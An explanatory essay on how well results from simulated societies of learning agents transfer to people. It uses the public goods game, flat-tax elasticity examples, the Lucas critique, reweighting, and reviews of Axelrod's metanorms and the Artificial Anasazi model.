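# How well do results from societies of learning AI agents transfer to human institutions?

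## What does it mean to use a society of artificial agents as evidence about people?

In social simulation, a researcher builds many artificial individuals on a computer, lets them interact under set rules, and observes what the group does. Social scientists have worked this way for decades with agent-based models (ABMs), in which every agent follows its own behavioural rules. More recently, researchers have filled simulated economies and communities with agents that learn by trial and error, or that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They use these societies to recommend taxes, negotiation tactics and rules for sharing resources. Simulations appeal to them because a computer can test thousands of tax schedules in the time a government needs to debate one. The advice is good only if it transfers, meaning that a rule or tactic developed on artificial agents keeps its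 effect, or at least its rank among the alternatives, when people face it.

### The public goods game

Experimental economists study cooperation with a simple game. Four players each hold 10 coins, and each secretly chooses how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among the four, whatever each of them put in. If $c_i$ is the contribution of player $i$, that player ends with

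$$\pi_i = 10 - c_i + \frac{1.6}{4}(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)$$

Each coin in the pot becomes 1.6 coins, and the giver gets back 0.4. So a player who gives a coin loses 0.6 of a coin, whatever the others do, while the group gains 0.6. If everyone gives everything, the pot grows to 64 and each player leaves with 16. If nobody gives, each leaves with 10. A player who keeps all 10 coins while the other three give everything leaves with 22, and the three givers get 12 each. Four players who care only about their own coins will therefore give nothing and end up with 24 fewer coins in total than if they had all given everything. In experiments, real people contribute more than this reasoning implies.

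The sharing rule in this game is a small institution, or mechanism, meaning a set of rules that decides who gets what given how people act. Tax schedules and auctions are also institutions in this sense. Suppose the experimenter instead divides the pot in proportion to what each player put in. Each coin then returns 1.6 coins to its giver, so even a selfish player gives everything. A social planner is the person or algorithm that chooses between such rules for a simulated society, in pursuit of a stated goal. A planner who wants the largest surplus (the total payoff that players keep over a game) has an obvious reason to prefer proportional sharing. A planner who cares about equality may not, because proportional sharing pays the rich more when players start with unequal holdings.

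### Four kinds of simulated player

To compare the two sharing rules in a simulation, a researcher must choose what kind of agent fills the four seats. There are four common kinds, and each gets its behaviour from a different source.

In an agent-based model (ABM), the researcher writes the agents' behaviour by hand. A rule might be "give one coin less than the group's average in the last round". Four agents with this rule who start at 8 coins will give 7, then 6, and reach zero in the ninth round. The decline looks like the slow collapse of cooperation in a real group, but the researcher wrote it into the rule.

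A reinforcement-learning (RL) agent starts by contributing more or less at random, receives a numerical reward, here its coins, and shifts towards the choices that earned the most reward. Under equal sharing, each coin it contributes costs it 0.6 coins, so over many one-round games its contributions drift to zero. Under proportional sharing, they drift to 10. Its behaviour comes from the reward the researcher chose and the opponents it met in training. Training only against copies of itself or other agents in training, with no human data, is called self-play. With a different reward, such as coins minus a penalty for ending up richer than the others, the same algorithm may learn to contribute.

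Behavioural clones, also called virtual players, are neural networks trained on records of human play to predict what a person would do next. After three rounds in which the others gave 8, 6 and 4 coins, for example, a clone outputs the sort of contribution that people in the records made at that point. This brings in human generosity and grudges without anyone having to write them down. But the records come from particular people under particular rules. If all of them played with equal sharing, the clone's predictions about proportional sharing are extrapolations. This is an instance of the Lucas critique, the argument that behaviour measured under one policy may change when the policy does.

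A language-model (LLM) agent reads a description of the game, perhaps with a character attached, such as a 45-year-old nurse with two children, and returns a number of coins and often a reason. Its behaviour depends on the text it was trained on, its later training to follow instructions, and the wording of the prompt. Sensitivity to wording is a problem peculiar to this kind of agent. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) points out that a modeller can present the same social fact as a raw number, a share of the group, or an anecdote about a named person, and the model may react differently to each. For example, it might return a different number of coins after reading "Three of the four gave everything" than after reading "75% gave everything".

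### From the simulation to people

When a simulation of this sort favours one rule over another, we can ask about both the internal and the external validity of the result. Axelrod (2005), in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, defines internal validity as the program correctly implementing the model, and warns that this is harder than it sounds. He spent several weeks finding out whether one counterintuitive result of his own came from the model or from a bug. Chance can also mislead, so he advises several dozen runs with the same settings and different random numbers. External validity is the degree to which a finding from one setting and population holds in another, and the program alone cannot establish it.

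Written out in full, the inference from simulated players to people has four lines:

1. Proportional sharing beats equal sharing in the simulation.
2. The simulated agents respond to the difference between the two rules as people would.
3. The real setting neither contains nor lacks anything that would reverse the result.
4. So proportional sharing beats equal sharing for people.

Internal validity secures the opening line, and most of the trouble lies in the two that follow it.

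The premise about the agents' response can hold even if the agents don't match people exactly. Agents that give three coins fewer than people under both rules would still point to the right rule. But agents that reproduce human contributions perfectly under equal sharing may still react wrongly to the change, because a match under one rule doesn't show how they will respond to another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tests separately whether language-model populations reproduce the levels of behaviour in published human experiments and whether they reproduce its directions. It uses equivalence tests, which require the gap between agents and people to fall within a set tolerance, whereas many earlier studies relied on results that looked alike.

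The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) discusses the work of the philosopher Wendy Parker, which provides a further test of this premise. Parker asks whether the simulation would have been unlikely to give its result if the hypothesis were false. Self-interested RL agents do badly on this test. They will give everything under proportional sharing and nothing under equal sharing because those choices earn them the most coins, and they would do so whether or not real people were anything like them. Their behavior confirms a calculation that anyone can do on paper, so it is weak evidence about people.

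The simulated setting can also differ from the human one. The program records every contribution to the pot without error, but members of a village irrigation fund may have to report what they gave. If three members honestly give 10 coins and the last gives nothing but reports 10, the fund pays all four the same, and the liar leaves with 22 coins, exactly as under equal sharing. The advice fails even if the agents were perfect copies of people, because the simulation left out lying. Results from small groups can also fail to hold in larger ones. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* argues that likeness between one agent and one person is not enough, since the processes that connect agents may lose their meaning as the population grows. For instance, gossip has sustained cooperation among language-model agents in groups of five or nine, but that is little evidence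 about a town. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) goes further and treats the setting as the central problem. It argues that researchers should state and test their assumptions about who interacts with whom, who sees what, and how institutions act on the agents, and should stop treating a correlation with human totals as sufficient.

This also explains why a trial with paid participants settles only part of the matter. When researchers recruit people online to play the same game the agents played, they test whether people respond as the agents did, but they keep the coins, the four seats and the error-free record. A good result is evidence that a rule worked in a game with paid participants. Claiming that it would work in a society needs another argument, because people in a society live under a rule for years, talk about it, find its loopholes and sometimes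 vote it out.

### Possible, better, and by how much

Simulations can support claims of very different strength, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one.

The weakest claim a society of artificial agents can support is that an outcome is possible, a use Axelrod lists as existence proof. The best-known case in social science is Thomas Schelling's segregation model, in which two groups of agents live on a chessboard and move if too few of their neighbours are of their own kind. Even when the agents wanted only about 30% of their neighbours to be like them, they ended up in segregated blocks. This refuted the assumption that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice, but it didn't show what had caused segregation in any actual city, where strong prejudice may well have been the reason.

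A researcher who claims that one rule ranks above another needs agents whose response goes in the same direction as people's. A researcher who claims an effect of a certain size needs agents whose response also matches in degree. In the public goods game, self-interested RL agents produce a surplus of 40 coins under equal sharing and 64 under proportional sharing, a gain of 24. Suppose, for illustration, that people give 5 coins each under equal sharing and 8 under proportional sharing. Their surplus would be 52 under equal sharing and 59.2 under proportional sharing, a gain of 7.2. The two rules would rank in the same order for people as for the agents, but the agents' gain would be more than three times as large.

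Even the ranking of two rules may not transfer from agents to people once one of them costs something to run. If someone has to spend 10 coins on checking contributions, proportional sharing still wins easily among the agents, by 54 to 40, but among the people in the example it now loses, by 49.2 to 52. Rankings are robust when one rule is free and far better than another. When the rules are close, or one is expensive, the ranking depends on the size of their effects, which may differ between agents and people.

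### Tools for exploration, or stand-ins for experiments

Methodologists disagree about what kind of evidence a simulation provides. One position is that a simulation is a tool for exploring ideas. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, a RAND study for the US Army, observes that nobody can validate a predictive model of most systems that policymakers care about. A run of such a model is "a computational experiment that yields information about the model itself", and analysts get into trouble when they mistake it for a forecast. Bankes tells a fictional story of military chiefs who commission a combat simulation that includes every conceivable detail. It grows to several million lines of code, nobody can explain its results, and small changes in the inputs occasionally swing the outcome. The simulation eventually collapses, and work on a successor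 begins at once.

Bankes proposes building many small models, each for a particular question, instead of a single large one, and using them to support an argument for the conclusion. For the sharing rules, this means running the game with stingy agents, generous agents, agents who copy their neighbours and agents who lie, and seeing whether proportional sharing wins with each population. If it does, the case for it does not depend on knowing which population is the true one. If it fails only among the liars, the decision depends on whether anyone can check contributions. Axelrod takes a similar view. He calls simulation "a way of doing thought experiments" and wants the assumptions simple enough for the researcher to understand any surprise, though he accepts that a model meant to forecast interest rates has to be accurate and may have to be complicated.

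The rival position treats simulations as surrogates. The philosopher of economics Uskali Mäki holds that theoretical models, laboratory experiments and computer simulations all use one thing, the surrogate, to learn about another, the target. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* gives the example of a working scale model of San Francisco Bay, which the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to study possible interventions in the real bay. Aki Lehtinen and Jaakko Kuorikoski argue that a computer program has no important role as evidence when an economist uses it only to work out the consequences of a set of assumptions. A true simulation, in their view, imitates the economic phenomenon itself.

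One objection is that a simulated society contains no people, whereas the model bay does contain water. Gilbert and Troitzsch made a similar point in 1999, arguing that an experimenter controls the actual object of interest while a simulator experiments on a model of it. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that experimenters do not always manipulate their exact target either, as when students playing for coins stand in for taxpayers. In both cases it takes "an argument of some substance" to establish external validity, and Parker holds that what matters is relevant similarity to the target, whichever method a researcher uses. That seems right, but experiments with people still have an advantage here because paid participants already have human motives. A simulated player has only the motives that its rules, reward, records or training text gave it, and its builder has to show that these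 are similar enough to human ones.

Bankes's argument depends on validation being infeasible, which is mostly true for a national tax system. But anyone with a modest budget can check the results of a four-player game by recruiting people to play it. The surrogate view is therefore defensible for short games, where researchers can directly test whether the agents behave like people, and much harder to defend for whole societies.

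An algorithmic planner complicates this because it scores many rules and returns the highest scorer, which treats each simulated score as a measurement of how the rule would do in practice. A researcher who holds the exploration view can still run the search, but should use it to draw up a shortlist rather than to pick a winner. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a design study in emergency preparedness, likewise presents simulations with language-model agents as complements to existing policy tools. It also notes that as users come to trust a simulation, they may overlook its errors and demographic biases.

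## Why might a rule that works on artificial agents fail on people?

A flat income tax is the simplest example of the harm done when agents react to a rule change more strongly or weakly than people do, because finding the best rate takes only a little algebra.

### A flat tax with the wrong agents

Suppose that everyone pays the same share $t$ of their income, and that the government wants as much revenue as possible. Set total income without any tax to 1. As the rate rises, people work less or report less, and total income falls to $(1-t)^e$. The exponent $e$ is the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which income rises when the share that people keep, $1-t$, rises by 1%. If $e$ is 0, nobody reacts to the tax at all. Revenue is the rate times the income that remains:

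$$R(t) = t(1-t)^e, \qquad R'(t) = (1-t)^{e-1}\,[1-(1+e)t]$$

It peaks where the square bracket equals zero, at $t = 1/(1+e)$.

Suppose a researcher builds agents that turn out to have an elasticity of 0.2. A search for the best tax rate returns 83%, with a forecast revenue of 0.582. Now suppose that people have an elasticity of 0.5.

| Tax rate | Revenue from the agents ($e = 0.2$) | Revenue from people ($e = 0.5$) |
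|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.435 | 0.354 |
| 67% | 0.535 | 0.385 |
| 83% | 0.582 | 0.340 |

A government that follows the advice and sets a tax rate of 83% collects 0.340, which is 42% less than the forecast. A rate of 67% would have raised the most, and even 50% would have raised more than 83%. People also earn less at the advised rate, with a total income of 0.41 compared with 0.71 at 50%.

An 83% tax rate raises more revenue than a 50% rate only if the elasticity is below about 0.465. If the human elasticity were 0.4, the 83% rate would raise far less than forecast (0.407 instead of 0.582), but still more than the 50% rate.

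All of these elasticities are within the range that economists find in real data. Neisser (2021), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*, gathered 1,720 estimates from 61 studies. The estimates average 0.287 for income before tax deductions and 0.403 for income after them, and economists often disagree about which figure to use. Kleven, Kreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Micro versus Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, use Danish administrative records to estimate an earnings elasticity of roughly 0.2 in the short run and 0.5 in the long run, so both columns of the table can describe the same population. The constant exponent is a simplification, though. Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2010), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*, warn that an elasticity estimated around the current tax system may not hold for a change as large as a jump to 83%.

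### Why agents and people react differently

One reason is that people have motives the agents lack. Suppose a rule for splitting 10 coins lets one player propose a division and the other accept or reject it, with rejection leaving both with nothing. An agent that maximizes only its own coins accepts an offer of 1, because 1 is more than 0, so a planner who tests the rule on such agents sees no coins wasted. People often reject an offer that low, out of fairness or spite, and then both players get nothing.

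Habit and inattention may also make a rule fail on people. Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2017), in *Taxing Humans*, argue that psychological biases lead people to respond differently to tax incentives that are equivalent on paper. For instance, a shopper may overlook a sales tax added at the till but notice the same tax on a price tag. An agent that only computes how much money it will have left responds to both in the same way. Rees-Jones and Taubinsky also argue that welfare calculated without these biases is neither an estimate of actual welfare nor a bound on it, so a planner can't even treat it as a best case.

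Agents may also adapt more quickly and skilfully than people, or less so. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train simulated workers and a tax-setting planner together. Over about a billion training samples, the workers learned to move income between tax years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets. Few taxpayers get that much practice, though rich people can hire experienced accountants. Simulated workers can also face fewer constraints than real ones. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a similar problem to workers simulated by a language model. Each worker can choose any number of weekly hours from 0 to 100 and adjusts fully within the tax year, which the researchers list as a limitation. *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, a study of Danish tax records, describes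 a labour market in which employers set the hours and workers must search for a new job to change them. Larger jumps in the tax rate produce larger elasticities in that market because they are more likely to make the search worthwhile. A worker may therefore ignore several small tax rises but react to a big one.

Some human responses are missing from the simulations. Saez and colleagues list what taxpayers can do besides working fewer hours: work less intensely, change career, take pay in another form or another year, avoid tax legally, or evade it. When the United States announced in 1986 that the tax on capital gains would rise the next year, investors rushed to sell before the increase. A state that taxes cigarettes has to account for smuggling as well as for people who quit. The workers in *LLM Economist* choose hours and, in one version, vote. The agents in *The AI Economist* move around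 a map, gather materials, trade and build houses. Neither group can hide income, protest or emigrate. Neisser's averages give a rough idea of how much one missing response can change the recommended tax rate. The flat-tax formula gives a recommended rate of 78% with the elasticity of 0.287, which leaves out deductions, and 71% with the elasticity of 0.403, which includes them.

The same agents can lead the planner to set different tax rates depending on where they start. In one of Zheng and colleagues' worlds, water separates a resource-rich half from a poorer half. When the two most skilled builders started on the rich side, the planner set lower rates on incomes of 204 to 510 coins than on incomes below 84. When they started on the poor side, it did the opposite. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that the method adapts well. But before using either schedule, a government would have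 to find out which of the two starting positions its country resembled.

Even agents with human motives and abilities can settle on different behavior from people if the game has several equilibria (an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by being the only one to change). Suppose four players have 10 coins each, and a fund pays each of them 20 if all four put in their 10, but otherwise keeps whatever it received. If everyone gives, each player ends with 20, and a player who backs out has only 10. If nobody gives, each keeps 10, and a lone giver loses everything. A player who believes that each of the others will give with probability $p$ gains on average from giving only if $20p^3 > 10$, which requires $p$ to be above 79%. Agents that have trained together for a long time may have settled on giving, so the planner sees 40 coins become 80. Four strangers who each put $p$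 a little below 79% keep their coins, and the fund achieves nothing.

Finally, people's responses change over time. In Denmark, the elasticity was 0.2 in the short run and 0.5 in the long run. Kleven and colleagues explain that effort now raises earnings later, often through a change of job, so a tax that discourages effort takes years to have its full effect. A planner who tested the 83% rate in a short trial might measure an elasticity of 0.2, conclude that the agents' result held for people, and then see revenue fall as careers adjusted.

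### The Lucas critique

Behaviour can also change because the policy itself has changed. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned this into a general objection to the large statistical models that governments were using to compare policies. Such a model has the form

$$y' = F(y, x, \theta, \varepsilon)$$

Economists modelled next year's economy as depending on this year's economy, policy, chance, and a set of numbers that describe behaviour, such as how much of an extra dollar people spend. They estimated these numbers from past data and kept them unchanged when they ran the model under various policies. Robert Lucas objected that the numbers summarise people's decisions, which depend on the policy people expect. A new policy therefore changes the numbers, and the old estimates no longer apply. He added that a model's success at short-term forecasting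 is no evidence that it can compare policies.

One of Lucas's examples is an investment tax credit, which lets firms take part of the price of new equipment off their tax bill. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms believed every tax change was permanent. Consider a machine that costs 100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, with interest at 14% and a credit of 10. (The rates are Lucas's.) Using the machine for a year costs a firm the price plus interest, less what the machine is worth at the end. Without a credit, the cost is 114 − 85 = 29. With a permanent credit, the firm pays 90, but used machines are also worth 10% less, because buyers can get the credit on new ones. The cost is then 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1, a saving of 2.9.

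If the credit is instead available every other year and firms know this, a machine bought in a year with the credit costs 102.6 − 85 = 17.6 to use, and one bought in a year without it costs 114 − 76.5 = 37.5. Firms therefore wait for the credit and then rush to buy. The difference of 19.9 is about seven times the saving of 2.9 from a permanent credit. For a more realistic pattern, with the credit off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated a ratio of about 4.5, though he expected a slower adjustment of investment to make it somewhat smaller.

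Agents with fixed rules, such as "invest 3% more for each point of credit", make the same mistake, as do behavioural clones trained only on years when the credit was permanent.

### Two claims to have escaped it

Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its agents adapt to the policy while the planner adapts to them. This is true as far as decision rules go. A worker in the simulation learns how to respond to a tax of 40%, and learns a different response when the rates change. A standard regression on the agents' incomes and taxes gives an elasticity of about 0.87, but the usual formula for optimal taxes works best on these agents with an assumed elasticity of about 3. Much of the gap arises because the agents trade with one another, so a tax on one of them alters what the others earn. An economist who treated 0.87 as fixed would have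 chosen worse rates.

But the agents learn their rules from a utility function, a formula for what they want, and the researchers wrote that formula. The simplest economy in *The AI Economist* makes the dependence plain. A worker with hourly wage $\nu$ chooses hours $l$ to maximise income after tax minus a cost of working, $c\,l^{\delta}$. Under a flat tax, and ignoring the tiny part of its own tax that returns to it as a rebate, the worker does best with

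$$l = \left[\frac{(1-t)\,\nu}{c\,\delta}\right]^{1/(\delta-1)}$$

Income is then proportional to $(1-t)^{1/(\delta-1)}$, so the elasticity is $1/(\delta-1)$. The researchers set $\delta$ to 3.5, which gives an elasticity of 0.4 and a revenue-maximising rate of 71%. Setting it to 6 would give an elasticity of 0.2 and a rate of 83%, and setting it to 3 would give 0.5 and 67%. Better learning doesn't help, because an agent that learns perfectly only recovers the elasticity implied by its designers' choice of $\delta$. In the larger economies the elasticity also depends on trade and on the map, but it still rests on an assumed utility function and a fixed list of actions.

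The framework also makes assumptions about how people learn. Zheng and colleagues introduced the cost of labour gradually, then the taxes, and exposed the simulated workers to highly random rates early on to give them experience of many schedules. Real taxpayers usually meet a new schedule without such practice. Lucas thought that people's responses become predictable only when they and the forecaster share a view of the policy, and he recommended rules that the public can discuss and understand. The planner fits that condition poorly, because it resets the rates every year and uses schedules that Zheng and colleagues say nobody can explain intuitively. They don't recommend their schedules for any real economy, and they call for calibration to real data first. The framework avoids the error of assuming fixed decision rules, but it doesn't give a reason to expect its forecasts to hold for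 people.

Karten and colleagues argue that one version of their simulation mitigates the Lucas critique because workers vote at the end of each tax year on whether to keep or replace the planner, so the rules can evolve with the economy. But the critique concerns how people respond when policy changes, and an election only provides another way for policy to change. In their run with 100 workers, the leadership changed almost every year and each new planner reset the tax schedule, which by Lucas's argument makes responses harder to forecast. Any protection the simulation has comes from the workers choosing their hours anew under each schedule, which they would do without a vote. Their choices also rest on assumptions about utility. In the version with less rational workers, a worker who is dissatisfied with the tax loses half its utility if it is one tax bracket away from what it wants, a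 figure that nobody measured on people.

Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that Lucas's own method is open to his critique, as Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. Grossman's answer is to model the choice of policy as well. Letting simulated workers vote does this, and it could improve forecasts of which taxes a society will end up with. It would help only if the simulated workers vote as people do, which someone would also have to check.

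### When reweighting is enough

Simulated populations often have the wrong mix of people, with too many graduates or too few pensioners, and a common remedy is to match the mix to a census. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when this is legitimate. They complain that most writing on external validity lists threats, as the preceding pages do, and seldom states the assumptions that would permit a result to carry over. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. Write $P$ for probabilities in Los Angeles and $P^*$ for those in New York, and let $\mathrm{do}(x)$ mean that someone imposes treatment $x$ instead of letting people choose it. If $y$ is the outcome and $z$ is age, the effect in New York is

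$$P^*(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

The researchers take the effect at each age in Los Angeles and weight it by the share of New Yorkers of that age. This gives the right answer only if a 60-year-old in New York responds as a 60-year-old in Los Angeles does. The method allows the two populations to differ in traits measured before the treatment, but it requires people with the same traits to respond the same way in both.

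Suppose a tax rise makes simulated employees work 1 hour less a week and simulated self-employed workers 6 hours less. With equal numbers of both, the average cut is 3.5 hours. If the census shows that only 10% of workers are self-employed, reweighting lowers the average to 1.5 hours, which is a better estimate. But if real self-employed people cut their hours by 12, the true average is 2.1, and reweighting still gives 1.5. Changing the weights cannot reveal this error, because the weights come from the census and the error is in the simulated responses.

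Pearl and Bareinboim represent this with a causal diagram in which a marker $S$ points at every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Reweighting works if the measured traits block every path from $S$ to the outcome. When the simulated workers are language models, $S$ points directly at the outcome, because a neural network chooses the hours in one population and a person chooses them in the other, and no set of traits can block a direct arrow. The effect can sometimes still be estimated from data on the target population alone, which Pearl and Bareinboim call trivial transportability, but then the simulation adds no information.

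Census traits can also be mere stand-ins for the causes of behaviour, as a second version of the example shows. Here the researchers record language skill instead of age. Skill is correlated with age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. A New Yorker with a given skill may be much older or younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same skill, so the effect at each level of skill does not carry over between the cities. An occupation in a persona can be a similar stand-in. One entrepreneur in *LLM Economist* is 32, runs a small technology company, works more than 60 hours a week and thinks of higher taxes as a punishment for success. Many of the self-employed people in a census may be plumbers or shopkeepers with quite different savings, family duties and views on tax, so matching personas to the census by occupation may not match the causes of behaviour.

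Karten and colleagues also sample each trait independently from its overall distribution. If 40% of workers are under 40 and 10% are self-employed, about 4% of the simulated workers will be both. If the true share is 2%, and only that group reacts strongly to the tax, the simulation doubles the effect. Better census data can fix this error.

Matching the demographics of a real population can't fix the way the agents influence one another. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that networks of language-model agents drift towards consensus where real people go on disagreeing. A simulated town with the right ages, incomes and occupations could therefore agree on a tax that would divide a real one.

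Pearl and Bareinboim allow for every variable to change the size of the effect, and they note that an analyst who can rule some of this out can justify transferring more results. One way to do so is to assume that the gap between agents and people is constant, as with the agents who always gave three coins fewer in the public goods game. To defend that assumption, a researcher has to compare agents and people under at least two tax schedules.

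## What does the record of older agent-based models show?

Builders of older agent-based models seldom made even one such comparison. According to Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, modellers often gave their agents whatever rules seemed sensible, with no clear link to data or social theory. In the 2010s journals began to ask for models that matched real data, which many modellers found very hard to achieve. Other researchers have since examined some of the best-known models closely, and their findings are the nearest thing to a track record for simulated societies.

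### Axelrod's metanorms

In 1986 Robert Axelrod published two models of how a group comes to enforce a norm. Twenty agents repeatedly get the chance to cheat. An agent that cheats gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Before each chance, the program draws a probability of being seen, anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent cheats if its "boldness" exceeds that probability. Each agent that sees the cheating punishes it with a probability equal to its own "vengefulness". The punisher loses 2 points and the cheater loses 9. Every four rounds, agents that scored well above average leave two copies of themselves, agents well below average leave none, and the rest leave one. Random mutations then alter a few of the copies.

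Punishing cheaters benefits everyone but lowers the punisher's own payoff, so in this model vengefulness tends to die out and cheating takes over. Axelrod's other model adds a metanorm: agents may also punish anyone who saw cheating and did not punish it, which again lowers their own payoff by 2 and the target's by 9. Cooperation took hold in all five of his runs, each lasting 100 generations. He concluded that metanorms can prevent cheating if the starting conditions are favourable enough. Applied to human institutions, this would mean that a community should penalise members who fail to enforce its rules.

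Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both models and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed that the norm collapses without metanorms. With metanorms, they too found the norm in place after 100 generations in almost every run, but it usually collapsed in longer runs. Axelrod's later advice to do several dozen runs would not have exposed this, because those runs would all have stopped too early.

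The collapse follows from how rarely anyone cheats once the norm is in place. Suppose that everyone always punishes, and treat boldness $b$ as a continuous number. An agent that becomes slightly bolder gains 3 points from each extra act of cheating and takes 1 from each rival, so it pulls ahead by 4. Those extra acts happen when the chance of being seen is about $b$. The 19 others will then take an average of $19 \times 9 \times b = 171b$ points from the cheat, and each spends $2b$ on doing so. Extra boldness therefore pays as long as

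$$4 - 171b + 2b = 4 - 169b > 0$$

and boldness settles at 4/169, or about 2.4%. Agents this timid cheat only when almost nobody is looking, so an agent that happens to see the cheating and ignores it is also unlikely to be caught. On average it can expect to lose $108b$ points to metanorm punishment, which is 2.6 points at this level of boldness, and punishing would have cost it 2. If boldness drifts below about 1.9%, forgiving becomes the cheaper choice. Vengefulness then falls, boldness rises, and the norm is gone.

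Galan and Izquierdo also changed details that Axelrod had no strong reason to set one way or the other.

| Version of the metanorms model | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's settings, 100 generations | Established in almost every run |
| Axelrod's settings, up to a million generations | Usually collapsed |
| Mutations a tenth as frequent | Collapsed much sooner, and more lastingly |
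| Metanorm punishment a tenth as costly to both sides | Collapsed quickly and stayed that way |
| Cheating earns 10 points instead of 3 | Established in almost every run |
| Parents chosen by contests between random pairs | Collapsed quickly, almost without exception |

A larger reward for cheating makes the norm more secure because agents cheat a little more often, which gives the others a reason to keep punishing. The change to metanorm punishment arguably makes the model more realistic. People grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but they seldom grumble as much at those who didn't complain. In Axelrod's version, an agent could gain at most 3 points a round by cheating and lose up to 3,078 by failing to punish. His paper also didn't specify some details, such as what the program does when all 20 agents have the same score. Galan and Izquierdo warn that handling such ties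 differently can change the long-run results significantly.

They do not blame Axelrod, since no computer in 1986 could have done what they did. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *An analysis of norm emergence in Axelrod's model*, later re-examined the assumptions behind the earlier evaluations and reached different results on how the length of a run matters. Under Axelrod's settings, metanorms still delayed the collapse. But the model does not define how many years a generation represents, so a community that adopted this extra layer of enforcement could not tell how long the delay would last.

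### The Artificial Anasazi

The Artificial Anasazi model simulates maize-farming households in Long House Valley, in the American Southwest, from the year 800 to 1350. A household of five needs 800 kg of maize a year and farms a plot within 1.6 km of its home, where the harvest depends on the land and on how dry the year was. The builders tuned the model until the number of simulated households followed archaeologists' estimates of the real number. This seemed to answer the complaint that simulated societies are not tied to data.

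Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and found that its fit depends on two settings that adjust how many households the valley can feed. The agents' behaviour improves the fit only modestly over assuming that the population always equals that maximum.

The yields listed in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* show why these settings have so much influence. In a normal year, a typical plot in the middle of the valley produces 821 kg, just above what a household needs. The tuned model multiplies every harvest by about 0.6, which leaves 493 kg. Even on the most productive land in the wettest years, the yield drops from 1,201 kg to 721 kg, so only plots that random variation lifts well above the average can feed a household on their own. The other setting controls the size of that variation, and tuning raised it from 0.1 to 0.4. A climate record and two adjustable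 numbers therefore produce most of the match, so the match is weak evidence that the simulated households make decisions as the real ones did.

The remaining settings are hard to pin down from the same data. In Janssen's best fit, a household lasts up to 38 years. The original builders' best fits drew this limit at random from between 30 and 36 years, or from between 25 and 38, depending on how they measured the fit. Modellers call this equifinality, meaning that many different settings, or even different mechanisms, reproduce the same observations about equally well. More archaeological data of the same kind might not help to choose between them. The builders also chose the settings to fit the valley's one known history, so the match could not test the model.

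Equifinality may be harmless if the aim is to describe the past, but it matters a great deal for advice, because models that fit the data equally well can lead to opposite recommendations. Suppose that in a public goods game every player's contribution falls from 8 coins to 7 to 6. The players could be giving one coin less than the group's average in the last round, or one coin less than they each gave last time, and no amount of data from such groups can separate the two rules. Now suppose that the organiser considers hiring one player who always gives 10. If the other three follow the group's average, their contributions level off at 6, since the average is then 7. If they follow their own last contribution, they go down to zero and the organiser has wasted the money.

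Schelling's segregation model has the same weakness. It cannot show what caused segregation in any actual city, so it cannot show whether a ban on redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in certain districts, would help there. Larooij and Törnberg point out that the model leaves out redlining, white flight and structural racism.

### Code that outsiders could not check

Unlike Galan and Izquierdo, other researchers have not always had a description precise enough to rebuild a model from. In 2002, Michael Macy and Yoshimichi Sato published a model of trust and market formation in the United States and Japan, and a later attempt to replicate it failed. Macy and Sato then released their source code, which Will (2009), in *Resolving a Replication That Failed*, had to study to identify the assumptions behind the published results. Janssen found smaller mismatches between description and program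 in Artificial Anasazi. The paper describes maize stores that shrink month by month, while the program advances one year at a time.

It is unclear how common such problems are, because few people have looked. Larooij and Törnberg write that researchers could almost never replicate agent-based models, and that some findings turned out to be software bugs. The source they cite, Wilensky and Rand's *Making Models Match* (2007), is milder in its own summary. Wilensky and Rand say that, apart from a few classics, most models had never been replicated by anyone but their developer, so it is unknown how many would have passed. In *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (2009), Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues later classified what can go wrong while someone builds a model. An artefact, in the sense Galán and Izquierdo had used, is a result that comes from some detail the researcher thought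 unimportant. It can enter through the design, the translation of a verbal description into code, or the way the computer rounds numbers.

Even when a simulation's code is public, its results can depend heavily on its settings. CovidSim, an epidemic simulation from Imperial College London, helped to guide British policy in the spring of 2020. In 2021, Edeling and colleagues analysed its 940 input parameters and found 19 to which the output was most sensitive. The simulation could amplify uncertainty about these inputs by up to 300% in its predictions. Even allowing for this uncertainty, it described the observed data poorly, so better estimates of the inputs would not have been enough to make it accurate.

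### Forecasts on new data

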